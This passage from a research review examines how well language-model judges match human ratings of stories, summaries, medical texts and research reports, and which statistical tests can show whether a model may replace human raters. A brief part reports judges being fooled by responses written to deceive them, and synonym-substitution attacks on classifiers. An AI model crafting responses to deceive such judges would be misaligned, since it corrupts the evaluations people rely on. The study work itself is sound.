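The trained judge's 57% is also hard to compare with its 78% on Reddit stories. The Reddit figure measures agreement with the total vote of many readers, while the newer figure measures agreement with individual readers' choices. If readers' tastes differ, even a perfect judge of the majority's taste would often disagree with individuals. Still, readers were comparing the stories the judge ranked best and worst out of 64, and they only modestly preferred the best. A developer who used the judge to choose between two random drafts should expect readers to agree with it less often.

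Its judgments also reflect the preferences of Reddit's voters, who are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, according to surveys that Fein and colleagues cite. They add that people upvote partly for social reasons. They did not test whether professional writers would make the same choices.

A judge trained or calibrated on one generation of models may need checking again for the next. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for freelance projects that opens the finished work much as a client would. The researchers calibrated it on earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

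## Whether the findings carry over to other writing tasks

Summaries, translations and answers to factual questions come with something to check them against, unlike stories and chat, so an LLM judge might do better on them. Chiang and Lee tried one such task alongside the stories in their 2023 paper.

### News titles altered to fool a classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as news titles by topic. One way to attack it is to replace words in a title with synonyms until the classifier picks the wrong topic. The altered title should still read naturally and keep its meaning, and researchers usually ask people whether it does.

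Chiang and Lee ran three well-known attack programs, Textfooler, PWWS and BAE, and took 100 pairs of original and altered titles from each. Three English teachers and ChatGPT rated, on scales from 1 to 5, how natural and fluent each title was and how strongly they agreed that the altered title kept the original's meaning.

| Titles | Fluency: teachers | Fluency: ChatGPT | Meaning kept: teachers | Meaning kept: ChatGPT |
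|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.55 | 4.32 | – | 5.00 |
| Textfooler | 2.17 | 2.12 | 1.88 | 2.06 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 2.42 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 3.71 |

The 5.00 comes from a check in which ChatGPT compared titles with exact copies of themselves and gave full marks every time.

Like the teachers, ChatGPT ranked the original titles highest, followed by BAE's versions and then those of the other two programs. But it was more lenient, especially with BAE. BAE's changes lowered the teachers' fluency ratings by 1.54 points and ChatGPT's by only 0.61. A researcher with only ChatGPT's scores would pick the right attack program but greatly underestimate the damage it does. Davinci's story ratings had a similar weakness.

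ChatGPT also rated PWWS as more fluent than Textfooler, although the teachers' averages were almost identical. Chiang and Lee note that two of the three teachers preferred PWWS, so ChatGPT agreed with the majority. This agreement is weak support for ChatGPT's rating, because the third teacher preferred Textfooler strongly enough to cancel out the other two.

### When human ratings depend on a reference

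Wang and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT easily beat older metrics on short stories, ran the same kind of test on three sets of news summaries. On one set, SummEval, ChatGPT's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.425, compared with 0.385 for the best version of BARTScore and 0.192 for ROUGE-1. On another, NewsRoom, BARTScore did better, reaching 0.650 compared with 0.504 for ChatGPT and 0.119 for ROUGE-1.

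ChatGPT also judged data-to-text generation, in which a program describes structured data, such as a table, in ordinary sentences. Its best correlations with human ratings were 0.316 for naturalness and 0.310 for quality, compared with 0.335 and 0.343 for the best older metric. ChatGPT was therefore competitive but did not have the large lead it had on stories, partly because the older metrics work better when they can compare a text with its source or a good reference.

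ChatGPT did much worse on the third set of summaries, RealSumm. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.195 even when the prompt included the reference summary, while ROUGE-1 reached 0.498. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the rating method. People listed the pieces of information in a human-written reference summary, then counted how many of them each machine summary mentioned. A summary that resembled the reference therefore got a high score, and ROUGE measures that same resemblance.

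The human raters counted facts, while ChatGPT awarded stars, so they were measuring different things. The result doesn't rule out that ChatGPT could have counted the facts if the prompt had asked for that. It does show that the usefulness of a correlation depends on what the human ratings measure. A developer who wants readable summaries would learn little from how closely a judge agrees with RealSumm's ratings.

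### Good summaries and close contests

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, used SummEval to test whether a language model still works as a judge when the systems it evaluates are good or similar in quality. They used summaries of the same 100 articles from 12 systems that write in their own words. Three experts had rated every summary.

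Shen and colleagues compared twelve systems in all 66 possible pairs and checked whether a judge preferred the same system in each pair as the experts did. They then looked separately at the 11 pairs with the closest human scores. The figures below are averages over SummEval's four dimensions, which include consistency with the article.

| Judge | Correct out of 66 pairs | Correct out of the 11 closest |
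|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, giving a reason and then a score | 58.5 (89%) | 7.0 (64%) |
| ChatGPT, choosing from described scores | 57.0 (86%) | 6.75 (61%) |
| GPT-4, giving a reason and then a score | 56.0 (85%) | 6.75 (61%) |
| BARTScore, with extra training | 51.5 (78%) | 7.0 (64%) |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.75 (68%) | 3.75 (34%) |

One in two is a fairer figure for chance than the one in three Shen and colleagues use. They allow for ties, but exact ties are rare when each system has 100 summaries. Someone with a one-in-two chance on each pair would get at least seven of 11 right about 27% of the time, so there is no good evidence that ChatGPT did better than a coin toss on close pairs. It did no better when shown the two systems' summaries side by side, getting 6.5 pairs right.

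GPT-4 matched the experts better than ChatGPT on single summaries. Its Spearman correlation with them was 0.556 for consistency and 0.498 for fluency, while ChatGPT's was 0.423 and 0.285. But GPT-4 was no more accurate than ChatGPT at picking the better system. This is another reason not to assume that progress in rating single summaries carries over to comparing systems, or the reverse.

#### Does agreement fall as the writing improves?

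Shen and colleagues also measured whether a judge agrees less with people about better systems. For each system i, let Qᵢ be its average human score and Pᵢ the correlation between the judge's and the experts' scores for its 100 summaries. The "meta-correlation" is

M = ρ([Q₁, …, Q₁₂], [P₁, …, P₁₂])

where ρ is an ordinary correlation coefficient. If the judge works equally well at every level of quality, M is near zero. For ChatGPT, the Kendall version was −0.64 for consistency and −0.61 for fluency. A value of −0.64 means that in 54 of the 66 pairs of systems, ChatGPT agreed less with the experts about the better system's summaries. GPT-4 improved to −0.24 on consistency but fell to −0.85 on relevance.

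Shen and colleagues conclude that judges become less reliable as summaries improve. Part of the drop in their agreement with people could simply reflect how little the scores of the best summaries vary. The best systems scored above 4.7 out of 5 for consistency, so nearly all their summaries had top marks. A fourth human expert might show the same drop. ROUGE's correlations with human scores did not fall significantly, but they were already so low that they had little room to fall.

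In both cases, a developer can learn little from the judge's scores about which of a good system's summaries people would prefer, and that matters more to the developer than the cause. Tutone and colleagues' judge had the same problem with recent stories.

Shen and colleagues suggest scoring the texts with two different prompts as an easy check, and bringing in human evaluators if the scores disagree. For consistency, ChatGPT matched the experts best on the systems where its two prompts agreed. For relevance, agreement between the prompts did not predict how well ChatGPT matched the experts.

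### Twenty datasets at once

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) made the broadest comparison across tasks, testing 11 models on 20 datasets with over 70,000 rated items. It used the human raters' instructions as prompts where available. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, had an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings on a scale. For labels such as "safe" or "unsafe", its average kappa was 0.28.

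The results vary very widely around those averages. The table covers the eight datasets that had both ratings on a scale and several raters per item. The human benchmark is the correlation between one rater's scores and the combined scores of all raters, including that rater's own, so it is too high, as Chhun and colleagues' was.

| Texts | GPT-4o | Human benchmark | Raters' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
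| Machine-written recipes | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Replies in everyday written dialogue | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Replies in telephone conversations | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| English–German translations, 2020 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Chinese–English translations, 2020 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Topical-Chat replies | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| PersonaChat replies | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.33 |

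GPT-4o beat the benchmark on recipes and came close to it on NewsRoom, but fell far below it on Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. No model was best on every dataset. On SummEval, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.35 and the open model Mixtral-8x22B scored 0.54.

#### A doubtful result for chat

Earlier results on the same dialogue collections were much better than the last two rows suggest. When Chiang and Lee asked ChatGPT an open question about Topical-Chat replies, its ratings correlated with people's at between 0.46 and 0.61, even though ChatGPT is an older and weaker model than GPT-4o.

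The prompts may explain part of this. Bavaresco and colleagues told the models to answer with one of the listed options and not explain, and Chiang and Lee had also gotten poor results with that kind of prompt. Bavaresco and colleagues also took a single answer instead of averaging 20. Each set had only 60 items, and most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The raters' alpha of 0.08 is also surprisingly low, since the researchers who collected the ratings reported correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between raters. Alpha and correlation are different measures, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on this part of the study.

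Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model did badly on engagingness. But only two of their datasets, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, included human ratings of engagingness on a scale, so the problem could lie with those datasets. With Chiang and Lee's open question, ChatGPT did better on engagingness than on any other dimension. The high correlations for verbosity could also be specific to recipes, because they come only from the recipe data.

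#### Experts, lay raters and machine text

All the models' ratings on a scale correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. But the two groups mostly rated different things, so the difference could come from the task. For instance, non-experts judged whether a reply was plausible in everyday conversation, while professional translators judged translations.

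One dataset allows a fairer test, because experts and crowd workers both labelled the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. GPT-4o's agreement was about equally poor with both groups and worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.20 for the experts and −0.22 for the crowd. The models tended to answer "unsafe" or "unsure" rather than "safe". Safety training may explain both this tendency and ChatGPT's low likability scores for violent stories.

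All the models also agreed with people more about human language than about machine-generated text. This fits the evidence that judges favour machine prose, but the human and machine texts again came from different tasks. For ratings on a scale, the human language came mainly from the two sets of conversations on which raters agreed most. Tutone and colleagues' comparison of human and machine stories is better evidence, because their raters answered the same questions about both.

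### Where people agree, judges usually do better

Disagreement between raters limits how well any judge can do, so the raters' agreement should help predict a judge's results. The eight datasets in the table give this some support, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.71 between the raters' alpha and GPT-4o's correlation with people. This calculation is not from the paper, and with only eight datasets the rank correlation falls just short of statistical significance.

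NewsRoom was one exception. GPT-4o reached 0.59 there, even though the raters' alpha was only 0.11. As the English teachers' relevance scores showed, a low alpha doesn't always mean that the ratings contain no pattern for a model to match.

The opposite exception is more worrying for anyone relying on a judge. One of the 20 datasets contains models' attempts to solve problems in propositional logic, and people labelled whether the reasoning was sound. They agreed perfectly, with an alpha of 1, but GPT-4o's kappa with them was 0.42 and Mixtral-8x22B's was 0.02. High agreement among people means that a judge could do well, but the judge must also be able to do the task. Models have become much better at reasoning since 2024, so the gap on this dataset has probably narrowed.

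### Questions with something to check

The clearest success comes from a task with a known correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models on grading answers from question-answering systems, most of which had looked up documents first. Three trained raters had compared each of 1,994 answers with the correct one and scored it 1 if it fully answered the question, 0.5 if it partly did, and 0 if it failed to or got the facts wrong. The models made the same comparison.

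The raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.801. To enter the top tier, a model needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the raters' average score. Its kappa with the raters also had to be no more than one standard deviation below the raters' kappa with each other. Of the 54 models, 27 qualified, including one with only 12 billion parameters.

Mixtral-8x22B had the highest kappa, at 0.813, although it had scored almost nothing on the logic problems. A judge can thus be as good as a person at comparing an answer with the right one, but fail when it has to work out for itself whether the reasoning is sound. This limits how far the findings of *Judge's Verdict* apply to stories, for which nobody can supply the right answer. The raters' high agreement also came partly from training, since they had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they could start.

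A model told only to judge "quality" must choose its own criteria, and ChatGPT was not very good at this. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, ChatGPT proposed criteria for four kinds of task, and three researchers reviewed them. The researchers approved 55% of the criteria for short stories, 57% for long answers to questions, 25% for school mathematics problems, and 16% for a set of 252 instructions covering everyday writing and other tasks. They rejected most of the others as unnecessary. ChatGPT also sometimes missed an obvious requirement, such as the number of sentences a story should have.

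Once ChatGPT had criteria, it did well on general ones such as fluency, but it failed to notice simple logical errors in solutions to mathematics problems, even though these are easier to verify than the quality of prose. GPT-4o did better a year later. In Bavaresco and colleagues' study, its ratings of models' reasoning on the same kind of problem correlated with people's ratings at 0.82.

Language models acting as judges can also be misled by a response that only looks correct. Bavaresco and colleagues included pairs of responses in which only one followed the user's instruction. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on ordinary pairs but 0.58 on pairs where the wrong response had been written to fool a judge. Mixtral-8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. Both kinds of pair had a clear correct answer, but on the harder pairs the models could not rely on appearance to find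 it.

### Medicine, where facts and expertise matter

Chiang and Lee warned in 2023 against using LLM judges for tasks that require factual knowledge, because a model's facts may be wrong. Medical researchers have used them anyway, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that applied them to clinical notes, diagnoses, medical answers and conversations with patients. It compares how well the judges agreed with human experts in the studies that reported one of three common measures of agreement.

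| Measure | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Share of matching verdicts | 13 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Most of these figures are higher than those for stories, but they may overstate typical agreement. They come from a minority of the 134 studies, and researchers who find that their judge agrees poorly with experts have less reason to publish results that depend on it.

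The lowest correlations were mainly for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts rated on several dimensions at once. For example, GPT-4o's ratings of counselling replies had a correlation of 0.483 with experts' ratings. Meng and colleagues found similar problems with judges of simulated therapy. Checking single statements in hospital summaries worked much better, with 89% agreement over 13,290 statements.

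Counselling doesn't always have the lowest correlations, however. The highest correlation, 0.938, comes from a study of psychosocial safety, a topic that sounds at least as subjective. That figure is for behaviour, one of the study's five dimensions. A detailed description of what counts as unsafe behaviour may make a vague question fairly concrete.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of human standard. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%. In another, 80% of verdicts matched, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.59 because one category dominated.

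Even a recent model can struggle when facts are slightly wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts to 0.24 on versions that researchers had altered. The drop resembles ChatGPT's failure to notice damaged dialogue replies.

Li and colleagues also describe judges that confused long-standing diagnoses with new ones, and others that gave high scores to fluent text despite factual mistakes. If the judge and the writer come from the same model family, they may have the same gaps in knowledge, and the judge will then approve errors that a clinician would catch.

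### Research reports and proposals

Research ideas are difficult to evaluate because judging them requires expertise, their value may not be clear for years, and two good ones can be hard to rank. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), an automated pipeline developed 40 ideas about language models, ran experiments and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 then compared pairs of reports. To check its verdicts, 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each judged one of ten pairs, with five people per pair.

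GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The model also matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 follows the experts' consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

To see what 68% means, suppose that a share p of experts prefer the more popular report in each pair. Two experts then agree with probability

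p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.58 when p is 0.7. A judge that always picked the more popular report would therefore match individual experts 70% of the time, or slightly less if p varied between pairs. By this estimate, GPT-5.5's 68% was close to the best possible result. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may have been no better than one expert. Because the experts agreed only slightly more often than chance, even a perfect match with their majority is weak evidence that the judge can recognise good research.

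The result was different for research proposals. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals written by language models with reference proposals reconstructed from publicly funded projects. Two human annotators agreed on 80.0% of comparisons of likely impact and 86.7% of comparisons of originality. A model trained to predict citations matched people's judgments of impact 76.7% of the time, and GPT-5.1 matched their judgments of originality 72.4% of the time.

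People probably agreed more about these proposals than about the reports because the proposals differed more in quality. In the main tests, GPT-4.1's proposals beat the references on originality only about one time in eight. The reports all came from a single pipeline, and people had rated the ideas behind them as similarly good.

Yet GPT-5.1 did worse than the human annotators on originality, the question on which those annotators agreed most. The percentages are consistent with about 30 comparisons, so the difference may be four or five verdicts. GPT-5.1 may also have been biased, because it wrote the reference proposals that it was comparing with other models' work.

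## Statistical tests of whether a model may stand in for raters

A correlation of 0.5 between a model's ratings and human ratings can be close to the best possible result on one set of stories and a poor result on another, depending on how noisy the human ratings are. So no single correlation value shows that a model can replace human raters. Researchers also need to know the highest correlation possible given that noise, and how well another person would have done at the same task.

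### The ceiling on a correlation

The limit used earlier for a perfect judge of dialogue is the square root of the average rating's reliability. If a story's shared score is the average that a very large number of similar raters would give it, then

reliability = Var(shared score) ÷ Var(average rating)

A perfect judge would give every story its shared score. The rest of the average rating is noise unrelated to that score, so the covariance between the judge's scores and the average ratings is simply Var(shared score). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the judge's expected Pearson correlation with the average ratings:

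r_max = √reliability

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling for datasets in which some items have more ratings, or noisier ones, than others. Reliability also predicts how well a second, similar panel would correlate with the first. To check this, Cumlin split the raters of a film dataset into two halves. The correlation estimated from one half and the actual correlation between the halves were both 0.73.

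A single new rater would match a panel's average less closely than a second panel would, and much less closely than a perfect judge would. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) warns against confusing these benchmarks. When 80 people rated the fluency of language learners, a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with their average, but a single trained rater reached only about 0.6.

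For HANNA, Chhun and colleagues published the reliability of the three-rater averages. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Quality | Reliability (95% interval) | Expected correlation: one new rater | Expected correlation: perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.48 (0.18 to 0.65) | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Coherence | 0.29 (0.10 to 0.48) | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Empathy | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.41) | 0.22 | 0.58 |
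| Surprise | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.37) | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Engagement | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.55) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Complexity | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 0.41 | 0.75 |

A judge with a Pearson correlation of 0.5 would be near the ceiling for coherence (√0.29 ≈ 0.54) but well below it for complexity (√0.56 ≈ 0.75). The ceilings are uncertain, with an interval for coherence from 0.32 to 0.69.

The correlations Chhun and colleagues published for their judges are Kendall's, so they can't be compared directly with these ceilings, which are Pearson correlations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a Pearson correlation of 0.54 would correspond to a Kendall correlation of about 0.36, and 0.75 to about 0.54. The Kendall ceiling, averaged over the six qualities, would be about 0.44. Beluga's 0.25 on single stories looks less weak against that ceiling, though a better judge could still score much higher.

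Newer judges come closer to these ceilings. In *EvolvR*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report Pearson correlations on HANNA of 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.49 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.32 for GPT-4.1. A small model they trained on HANNA's ratings reached 0.62, close to the six ceilings' average of 0.63. This comparison is rough, because they give one correlation for the whole dataset, which may differ from the average over six qualities. If it is about right, HANNA can no longer distinguish well between a very good judge and a perfect one.

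A "perfect" judge is one that perfectly predicts the ratings such raters would give. Three workers supplied more than 78% of HANNA's ratings, so a perfect judge would mostly reproduce what those three have in common. If all three overrated long stories, the judge would overrate them too.

More raters per story would raise the ceiling. With ten raters instead of three, the reliability for coherence should rise to about 0.58 and the ceiling to 0.76. In *SCRIBE* (2026), which used the same kind of ceiling to assess models' ratings, individual raters' scores correlated at only 0.25 to 0.40, but averages of eight ratings had reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.84.

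### Asking one model three times

Zhang and colleagues' dialogue study counted agreement between five runs of GPT-4 as agreement between annotators, which can be misleading. Chhun and colleagues treated the model Beluga's three answers per story as if they came from three raters, and found a reliability of 0.93 on coherence, compared with 0.29 for people. They advise caution in comparing the two figures, since a model's consistency depends mostly on settings such as temperature.

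A reliability of 0.93 means that Beluga would give nearly the same scores if asked again, but those scores could still be wrong. For example, a program that scored coherence by counting the letters in a story would have a reliability of 1.

Suppose a model's score for a story is the shared human score plus a persistent error, which comes from how the model reads that story, plus a random error that changes with every answer. After averaging k answers, the variance of the error is

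σ²_persistent + σ²_random ÷ k

Extra answers from a model reduce only the second term, its random error. People also misread stories, but in different ways, so a larger panel cancels out much of their persistent error as well. Beluga's coherence scores had little random error left to remove, so even an unlimited number of answers would raise their correlation with people's scores by less than 4% (1 ÷ √0.93 ≈ 1.04).

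Very high consistency may be a warning sign. Han and colleagues, whose test of grading models required agreement as well as correlation, note that it could mean either that a model is more reliable or that it oversimplifies complex cases.

### Leaving out one person at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people rate the same sample of texts, and the model rates them too. In most cases 50 to 100 texts are enough. The test then asks whether the model represents the group better than its individual members do:

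1. Leave out one person, j. For each text, measure how far the model's score f is from the scores h of the m − 1 remaining raters: D = √[Σ(f − hₖ)² ÷ (m − 1)]. Do the same for person j's score. For labels instead of ratings, use the share of remaining raters who chose the same label.
2. Let ρ_f be the share of texts on which the model is at least as close to the others as person j is, and ρ_h the share on which person j is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
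3. Allow for the model's lower cost by subtracting a margin ε from the person's result. The model beats person j if ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε.
4. Repeat this for every person and calculate the winning rate, ω = (number of people beaten) ÷ m. The model passes if ω is at least 0.5.

For the third step, score each text as 1 if only the person was at least as close, −1 if only the model was, and 0 for a tie. If d̄ is the average over n texts and s the standard deviation, the test statistic is

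t = (d̄ − ε) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the model. Because the model is compared with several people, Calderon and colleagues also apply a correction that limits the share of false wins.

Suppose the person left out gives one story a 2, the other two people give it a 4 and a 5, and the model gives it a 4. The model's distance from the other two is 0.71 and the person's is 2.55, so the model is closer on that story. If, over 100 stories, the person alone is closer on 30, the model alone is closer on 25, and they tie on 45, then ρ_f is 0.70, ρ_h is 0.75 and d̄ is 0.05, so the person did slightly better. With ε at 0.2, t is about −2.0 and the model still wins against this person, at least before the correction, but with ε at 0.1, t is about −0.7 and it doesn't.

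The choice of the margin ε can therefore decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. When they varied ε for four models, almost every model failed almost everywhere below 0.05, and almost every model passed above 0.3. Cost can justify a margin, but a model that passes with a margin of 0.2 isn't necessarily as good as an expert.

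They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Two of the models could not process images. The table shows the results with a plain prompt.

| Task | People | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
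| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
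| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |

None of the ten tasks involves stories. The closest are chatbot conversations, emotional support and summaries, and models mostly failed on those, even with the most generous margin. Adding four rated examples to the prompt let two models pass on the summaries. On emotional support, all the models passed on sensitivity, but all failed on four of the ten aspects. The failures tended to involve emotional intelligence or understanding of context, which matter in fiction too.

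The summaries also show that a model can do well on this test without being able to rank texts. Mistral-v3's scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the experts', yet it had the highest average ρ_f of the six models. The experts had given 89% of summaries full marks for consistency with the article. Mistral gave full marks about as often, and consistency was the only quality on which it passed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer scores in such cases, and testing each quality separately.

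### When the raters are poor

The test compares a model with the people on a particular panel, so it is easier to pass when the panel is weak. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hire poor raters on purpose to make a model look good. They ask researchers to report how much the raters agreed, and to use more texts and an ε below 0.1 if agreement is low.

With ratings on a scale, even that may not be enough. Suppose that three people score every story at random from 1 to 5, and a "model" gives every story a 3. The model is at least as close to the other two as the person left out on 86% of stories, while the person is at least as close as the model on only 46%, because a middle score is rarely far from anyone's. Given 100 stories, the model would almost certainly beat all three people, even though its scores ignore what the stories contain. In Calderon and colleagues' own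 simulations, which used categories instead of a scale, heavy disagreement generally made the test harder to pass.

The same research group has since addressed part of this problem. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human ratings per text, replace one of them with the model's, and check how Krippendorff's alpha changes. They repeat this on many random resamples of the texts. The model passes if it is statistically clear that

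α_mixed > α_human − 0.1 × (1 − α_human)

If the human raters' alpha is 0.40, for example, the mixed panel's must be above 0.34. The test doesn't require the same people to rate every text, so it suits crowd work. It also no longer rewards a model for giving everything a 3 when raters share a clear view, because that would lower the panel's agreement.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets, so strong recent models do pass more often than not. But the task mattered more than the model. On one dataset, the human raters' alpha was 0.90, and adding any of the 11 models tested to the panel lowered it to 0.61 or less.

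In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when people's agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Many story ratings fall below that. HANNA's published reliabilities imply that agreement between single raters is about 0.12 for coherence, 0.11 for surprise and 0.15 for empathy. The English teachers' alphas for likability were lower still. A pass on ratings like these would show that replacing a person with the model does little harm, but that is easy to achieve when people agree so little.

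A model can also pass the test when all raters are pooled and still fail it within some groups of raters. Four models passed the pooled test on a set of conversations that people had rated for safety. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A developer whose readers differ in taste would need to test each group separately, with at least three ratings per story from each group.

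### A few human ratings and many from a model

A developer who only needs a system's average score can combine human and model ratings using a method called prediction-powered inference. A model rates every text, and people rate a small random sample, which is used to estimate the model's average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the problem this solves, which is that the human sample alone gives an imprecise estimate and the model's ratings alone give a biased one.

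corrected mean = model's mean over all texts − average of (model's score − human score) over the sample

Suppose a model's mean rating over 1,000 stories is 4.2. People also rate a random 100 of them, and on those the model's ratings are 0.9 higher than the human ratings on average. The corrected mean is 4.2 − 0.9 = 3.3.

A constant bias can be corrected exactly, however large it is. If the model rated every story exactly 0.9 too high, this would be visible in the sample, and subtracting 0.9 would remove it. Errors that vary from story to story are harder to correct. If the model is 3 points too high on some stories and 2 points too low on others, a sample of 100 gives only an uncertain estimate of its average error, and the corrected mean can be less precise than the plain average of the 100 human ratings.

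A later version, PPI++, prevents this by adjusting how much the model's ratings contribute, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate, as a share of the variance with human ratings alone, is

1 − r² × (1 − n ÷ N)

Here r is the Pearson correlation between the model's and people's scores on individual texts, n is the number of texts that people rated, and N is the total number of texts. If people rate 100 of 1,000 stories, a correlation of 0.8 makes those 100 ratings as informative as 236 human ratings. The equivalent number falls to 129 for a correlation of 0.5 and 109 for a correlation of 0.3.

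This makes item-level correlation important even to someone who cares only about system averages. The ceiling on that correlation also limits how much human rating the method can save. For HANNA's coherence ratings, r can't be expected to exceed 0.54, so a perfect judge would make 100 human-rated stories about as informative as 135. For complexity, it would make them about as informative as 202. The method saves the most human work when the ratings are reliable, the model tracks them closely and there are many more texts than people could rate.

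The gain can be modest when comparing chatbots. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to help estimate how often users prefer each chatbot. The model's choice matched the human one 68.34% of the time. If there were no ties and both sides won equally often, that would be a correlation of about 0.37. With the same ratio of ten model votes to each human vote, 100 human votes would then give about as precise an estimate as 114 without the model. The paper therefore also trains classifiers to predict, from the prompt and the two answers, when GPT-5.2 will agree with people.

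The correction holds only for the kind of text that people rated. In Tutone and colleagues' study, the judge rated the novelty of human-written stories 1.17 points higher than people did, and that of machine-written stories 1.72 points higher. Correcting the machine-written stories' scores with the bias measured on human-written ones would give a novelty rating of 3.73, compared with 3.18 from people. Each system in a comparison, and each new version of it, therefore needs its own human ratings.

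Platforms that let users vote on chatbots may use earlier votes to choose which pair to compare next, so the sample is not random in the way the basic method assumes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings built this way. All these versions correct averages, so a developer can't use them to determine which of two drafts readers would prefer.
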